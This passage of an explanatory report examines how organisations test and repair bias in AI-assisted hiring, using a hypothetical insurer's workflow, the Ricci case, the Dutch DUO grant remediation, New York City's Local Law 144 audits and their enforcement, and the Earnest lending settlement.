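The example is also easy, because the woman is plainly the better candidate. In the insurance company's workflow, a guard would more often see two similar applicants with nearly equal scores, and a single ranking doesn't show whether the name made the difference. A guard that reads the scoring agent's reasons could miss the bias too, as Karvonen and Marks found. The guard would do better to rerun the application several times under another name and compare the scores. A guard that simply moved women up the list would create a new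 form of disparate treatment.

The company could also let a conventional predictor settle disagreements between agents, as Wu and colleagues did, or ask recruiters to check more files. People in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues largely followed biased recommendations, so recruiters should judge a sample of applications before they see any score.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

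For the insurance company, the most direct repair is to change the criterion that causes the disparity. It needs to find out whether it can drop the deduction for career gaps and still choose good claims handlers.

Two procedures can be equally accurate but differ in disparity, because accuracy measures how many mistakes are made, not who is harmed by them. The procedures have the most room to differ near the cut-off, where many applicants are about equally good. One may pick a qualified man where the other picks a qualified woman, and both picks are correct. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

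Suppose the company takes 600 past applications, half from women and half from men, and has recruiters judge who is qualified without seeing names. It then selects the 120 highest-scoring applications under each of three versions of the scoring prompt.

| Version | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Qualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deducts ten points for a gap | 52 | 68 | 0.76 | 96 (80%) |
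| B: counts relevant experience and ignores gaps | 58 | 62 | 0.94 | 96 (80%) |
| C: ignores experience altogether | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 84 (70%) |

Version B is a less discriminatory alternative to version A because it selects as many qualified people with a smaller disparity. If the company knew about B and kept A, it would have trouble defending itself against a disparate impact claim. Version C has no disparity, but it selects 12 fewer qualified people, so the company can reasonably reject it.

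A fuller search would try many versions with different criteria, prompts, models and deadlines. Before looking at any results, the company should decide how much accuracy it is willing to lose. It then discards the versions that lose more than that and looks among the rest for the smallest disparity by sex, race, age and disability. It checks all four because a version that helps women but hurts older applicants isn't a good repair.

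After such a search, the company should compare A and B again on applications the search didn't use. If A and B disagree about 30 of the 120 places, the margin of error on the number of qualified people is about six or seven, so equal totals don't prove equal quality. B also selects only six more women than A. And if the company tries 50 versions, the best result will be partly due to luck. The company should also check whether the recruiters marked applicants down for career gaps.

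### *Ricci v. DeStefano* and repairs that use group data

Version B applies the same rule to everyone, but the company chose it partly because more women succeed under it. A man who would have been shortlisted under version A might call that choice sex discrimination.

The leading US case on this problem is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for its fire department. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of White candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. Seventeen White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

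The Supreme Court ruled for them, 5–4. Justice Kennedy wrote that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Unequal pass rates are not enough without strong evidence that the test was not job-related, or that the employer had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the city had good reason to doubt a mostly written exam for a job that involves leading people at fires. In her view, nobody had a vested right to promotion, and the city had discarded the results for everyone.

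Opponents of repairs that take group membership into account can argue that any change an employer makes because of the racial breakdown of its results denies somebody a job because of race. The argument is strongest against separate pass marks. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Supporters can point out that an employer can't find or fix a disparate impact without looking at group totals. Kennedy also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Choosing version B before the next round begins fits that description much better than rearranging a shortlist after seeing who is on it.

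Reweighting and internal edits are harder to classify. Reweighting gives some past records more influence because of the person's race or sex, although every new applicant then faces the same model. Building the edit tested by Karvonen and Marks also requires group labels, but the edit moves everyone to the same midpoint, so it is more like hiding the name. *Ricci* does not settle either case. The insurance company faces less legal risk if it changes a criterion that the job doesn't require, records its evidence, and applies the change only to future rounds.

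### Putting past decisions right

Fixing an agent for future rounds does not help the people whose files it has already closed. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, faced this problem on a large scale after checking whether students who received the higher grant for living away from home actually lived away. Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024) reports that from 2012 DUO used an algorithm with risk indicators such as age and type of education. Staff also considered how far students lived from their parents, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). Students with a migration background usually live closer to their parents, so they received more home visits.

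After journalists exposed the pattern in 2023, the government apologised and repaid all the fines and the grants it had reclaimed, as Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports. It later added compensation, which Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation* puts at €500 for about 12,000 students whom inspectors had visited and €2,000 for 10,000 who had lost grants or faced other sanctions. Students who think they deserve more can submit evidence. The scheme will cost about €80 million.

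Paying everyone a fixed amount probably meant paying some students who had broken the rules, but the alternative was to make thousands of students prove, years later, that a fair system would not have penalized them. The agency had caused the problem, so it is reasonable for public funds to cover the cost of not knowing who was wrongly penalized.

The insurance company can follow the same principle. It should reopen all 40 files that the enquiry agent closed, 33 women's and 7 men's, because the deadline was unreasonable for everyone. Treating them alike also avoids a new claim of disparate treatment. If one in five would have reached the shortlist, about eight people lost an interview. To find out which ones, the company needs to run the files through the repaired workflow against the other applicants from that round. It then interviews those who would have made the shortlist. If it has already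 filled the posts, it adds interview places for them at the next vacancy, so that no new applicant loses a place.

It should do the same for earlier rounds that had the seven-day deadline, and rescore the applicants who lost points for a career gap. The letters should explain what went wrong and how to ask for a person to review the file. Applicants who never hear about the error can't correct their records or challenge the result, so the letters should go out even though a lawyer may worry that they admit fault.

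The company can close the case when version B has passed a test on fresh matched applications and a full live round has shown no new gap at any step. No other group should have worse results than before, and every affected applicant should have received an answer. The head of recruitment and the employment lawyer, who signed the original test results, should also sign the new results. The company then adds the career-gap applications to its fixed test set so that regular monitoring will catch the deduction if someone puts it back.

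## Fairness commitments compared with the testing actually done

After repairing its workflow, the insurance company might write on its careers page, "Our hiring AI treats applicants fairly." An applicant can't check that claim because it doesn't identify the AI, the groups or what would count as unfair. The company needs nine pieces of evidence to support the claim. The example below uses invented results for one characteristic, sex.

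| Evidence | Example for the claims-handler workflow |
|---|---|
| Definition | Equally qualified women and men reach the shortlist equally often |
| Tested version | The whole workflow as it stood on 4 May, with its models, prompts, documents and notes |
| Groups | Women and men, with separate reports for race, age and disability |
| Unit of analysis | One application for one vacancy, from submission to shortlist |
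| Results with uncertainty | 72 of 300 women's versions and 76 of 300 matching men's versions succeeded, a gap of 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 3.8 points against women to 1.1 in their favour) |
| Action threshold | Investigation if the impact ratio falls below 0.85 |
| Responsible person | The head of recruitment, who can switch the workflow off |
| Repair record | Career-gap deduction removed and reply deadline extended in April, affected files reopened |
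| Retest date | 4 November, or after any change |

This evidence supports the narrower claim that changing an applicant's sex made little difference to who reached the shortlist in May. The test was large enough to be informative, because even the unfavourable end of the interval is an impact ratio of about 0.85. But matched tests miss disparities caused by rules that apply to everyone, so the company should also publish its live selection rates.

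### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires employers to publish some of this evidence, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify, rank or recommend people, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in hiring or promotion. It applies to jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one.

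An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the whole sample's median. The audit must compare the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover age or disability.

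The employer must post a summary on its website that gives the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These applicants may ask for a different selection process, but this law doesn't require the employer to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

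Local Law 144 does not ban a tool for its audit results, however bad they are. The city's rules include a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance to employers, confirms that the law requires no specific action on the results, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

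The scoring rate can also miss a disparity because few employers select everyone above the median. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differed by 2 points, the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.85 even if the employer shortlisted only one applicant in ten, which would make the true ratio 0.70.

The department also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose an employer selects 20% of 200 women and 40% of 200 men, an impact ratio of 0.50. If the other employers in the pool select 40% of 9,800 women and 40% of 9,800 men, the pooled ratio is 0.99. The pymetrics data showed the same problem on a large scale.

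### How an employer can decide that the law doesn't apply

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The employer decides whether any of these applies. Two employers could therefore use the same software but have different duties, depending on how each describes its recruiters' work.

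Suppose the insurance company hires for a New York office and treats its agents as separate tools. The rules explicitly leave out software that only transcribes existing text, such as a tool that converts a CV from a PDF, so the parser probably needs no audit. The scoring agent does, because the workflow rejects anyone below 50 on the score alone. The enquiry agent closes files when a deadline passes, which is arguably neither a prediction nor a classification, so it might not need an audit even though it is the step with the worst disparity. Whether the ranking agent needs one depends on how much weight the recruiter gives its list. If the company says her own reading counts equally, the ranking may be out of scope, even if she usually follows it.

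For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

The researchers found no report for about 95% of employers, but the study doesn't show that these employers broke the law. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report where nobody can find it. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed employers on the researchers' behalf to ask what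 the search had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

Some employers test their tools but keep the results private. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. One employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two categories. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

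Published audits are therefore a poor guide to how many organisations test. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and cites an industry report that more than 98% of them use applicant-tracking software. But not all such software falls under the law, and 26 replies to an email are too few to estimate how common testing is. The share of employers that test could be well above 2%, but these sources can't show by how much.

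### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Each audit covers one tool, not a complete workflow. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found a much lower rate, nine of 386 (2.3%), but that figure counts individual ratios rather than audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios (2 for sex, 7 for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations), so if 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of one another, about four in ten audits would contain at least one.

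A ratio below 0.8 isn't always evidence of bias either. In the city's example of a selection tool, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. With one more selected, the ratio would have been 0.90. The law requires no significance test, and it lets auditors leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor could have omitted these women's ratio, though not their numbers or selection rate. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, auditors had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

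Missing answers to demographic questions are a bigger problem, and 83% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the highest and lowest selection rates each group could have had. If a of a group's n known applicants were selected and x people's group is unknown, then

a/(n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (a + x)/(n + x)

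In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, but another 250 people were of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. That is unlikely, but even if they had the same mix of races as everyone else, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.94. Across the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one.

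Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows artificial test data when an employer has too few records, but the department sets no standard for such data. One auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so comparing the scores of women and men revealed nothing about the tool.

Other audits used real data without making clear which employers the data came from. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues think these audits likely contain results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling data across employers allows this, but an applicant who reads JetBlue's audit can't tell how many of the people in it applied to JetBlue. In 62% of audits, the researchers also couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for.

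### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The review covered July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and that operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits.)

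The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as auditor independence and data quality. All 32 companies had published an audit, so reviewing them could not have identified employers that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

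Limited resources are a fair reason to set priorities, but the lack of evidence is a weaker defence because the department was relying on complaints while the hotline was misrouting them. Applicants would also struggle to complain about a tool if nobody had told them the employer used one. Sources disagree on whether the department may investigate proactively. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no such power, while the comptroller's auditors concluded that it may do so but rarely does.

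Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. It names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

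### What companies publish about their own tests

Salesforce, a business software company, has described how it tests an agent for bias in more detail than most companies have. In an undated article, it describes testing Agentforce for Service, its customer-service agent, with employees from different countries and backgrounds, including people with disabilities. The testers talked to the agent as invented characters, such as a teacher who switches between English and Hindi. They found it responded inconsistently to different English dialects, cultural references and statements about identity. The company says it then improved how the agent handles regional English, mixed languages, and words such as "partner" and "spouse".

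This kind of testing is good at finding problems that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but it doesn't measure disparities between groups. The article doesn't give the number of testers, the results for each group, or the level of inconsistency that would have delayed the launch. Salesforce could measure disparities by sending the agent the same 500 requests in several dialects and comparing how often it resolves them in each.

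| Organisation | What it tested | What it published | What an outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Accuracy on the BBQ stereotype questions | How a customer's workflow would rank applicants |
| Salesforce | A product, Agentforce for Service | The method and the areas it improved | How large any difference between groups was, before or after |
| Workday | Its recruitment software | A fact sheet that mentions bias testing | The results, which a court let it withhold from the plaintiffs in *Mobley* |
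| JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington | HireVue's tools | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | How much of the data came from each employer's own applicants |

None of these publications reports a test of a customer's complete workflow. Anthropic's system card comes closest to the standard of the nine-part example in one respect, because it gives numerical results for a named version, but it is the furthest from an actual hiring decision. The employers' audits are closer to that decision but less specific about what the auditor tested. Any of these organisations may have done further tests that it hasn't published.

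Public claims can go well beyond the evidence. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". As far as they could tell, the public version of that audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the vast majority of applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

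### The Earnest settlement

An organisation can also have a good written policy and not follow it. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations. The case concerns scoring models, fixed rules and human underwriters, not language-model agents.

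According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of Earnest's settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the company required its compliance officer to receive a written certification that every new lending criterion met its fair-lending policy, but the officer never received one. The attorney general also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or its underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems, although the underwriters could in practice overrule the models until 2018.

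A test might have found a problem with one criterion in Earnest's refinancing model. Until September 2017, the model scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate among former students of their college. The attorney general alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants without a green card. It trained a later model partly or wholly to reproduce earlier lending decisions, so that model could have repeated any bias in them.

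The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and its automatic refusal rules every year, and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must keep a list of every model with its parameters, training data, dates of use and test results. It must also name someone to lead the testing team, check its underwriters' decisions each year, and keep records of decisions for four years. It can no longer use a college's default rate or rank.

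These terms supply most of the nine pieces of evidence, and they cover people as well as software. But the settlement sets no fairness measure or threshold, so Earnest has to choose its own. Earnest also reports to the attorney general rather than the public, so borrowers may never see the results.

The attorney general brought the case under a consumer protection law. She argued that because Earnest advertised its lending technology, customers could reasonably expect it to have adequate safeguards against discrimination. No court ruled on that argument, but a company that advertises its AI should still assume that a regulator may ask to see how it was tested.

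### Why organisations don't test or publish more

Vendors and their customers often each have only part of what a fairness test needs. A vendor can inspect its model but may not see whom its customers hire, while a customer sees its own decisions but can't inspect the model. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, acknowledged that developers don't always understand how organisations will use their systems. Federal policy has since changed, but the problem remains. Vendors can fairly say that they don't choose their customers' pass marks, and employers can fairly say that they can't audit software they merely rent. New York nevertheless makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit.

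Contracts can solve much of this. The insurance company could require its vendor to provide a private copy of the software for matched tests, give notice before changing a model, and hand over logs of each score and model version. In return, the insurer could give an independent auditor its applicants' outcomes and demographic data, so neither company has to show everything to the other. A small employer has little power to demand such terms, but a group of insurers or a large public buyer would have more. Vendors can also give independent researchers access, as pymetrics did.

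Missing demographic data are harder to fix. Employers worry that questions about race or disability will put applicants off or look like preparation for discrimination. New York bars auditors from filling the gaps with inferred data, which protects applicants from wrong guesses but leaves some audits with little to analyse. Missing answers don't justify skipping tests, because an employer can still use matched applications. When it analyses real applicants' data, it can publish the range of possible ratios alongside the reported one.

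Employers have good reason to fear lawsuits. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants evidence against it, and complying with Local Law 144 does not protect it from federal claims. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, or $1,500 a day, and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. On those figures, a lawyer might well advise a client to break the disclosure law. Raising the fine would make breaking the law less attractive, but it might also encourage employers to claim that their tools are out of scope.

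A better approach is to protect organisations that test for bias and then fix the problems they find. The privilege for lenders' self-tests already works this way, and California lets courts consider the quality of an employer's testing. Organisations could also report confidentially to a regulator, as in the Earnest settlement, though this leaves applicants uninformed. Employers should also consider the risk of not testing, since the alleged lack of tests was part of the case against Earnest.

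Unclear duties give organisations another reason to wait. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe an Illinois amendment, in force since January 2026, that bans the discriminatory use of AI in employment and requires employers to give notice when they use it. An employer with offices in Chicago and New York must follow different rules in each city, while the federal government retreats from disparate impact enforcement. No single test satisfies every authority, but the employer can test its workflow thoroughly once and draw the figures for each authority from the same records.

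Lawmakers could make the duties clearer. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions. Each audit would use a standard format, identify the tool's version and cover more protected groups. The city could also require every employer above a certain size to declare which hiring software it uses and, if it considers a tool out of scope, explain why. Inspectors could then compare the declaration with how recruiters work.
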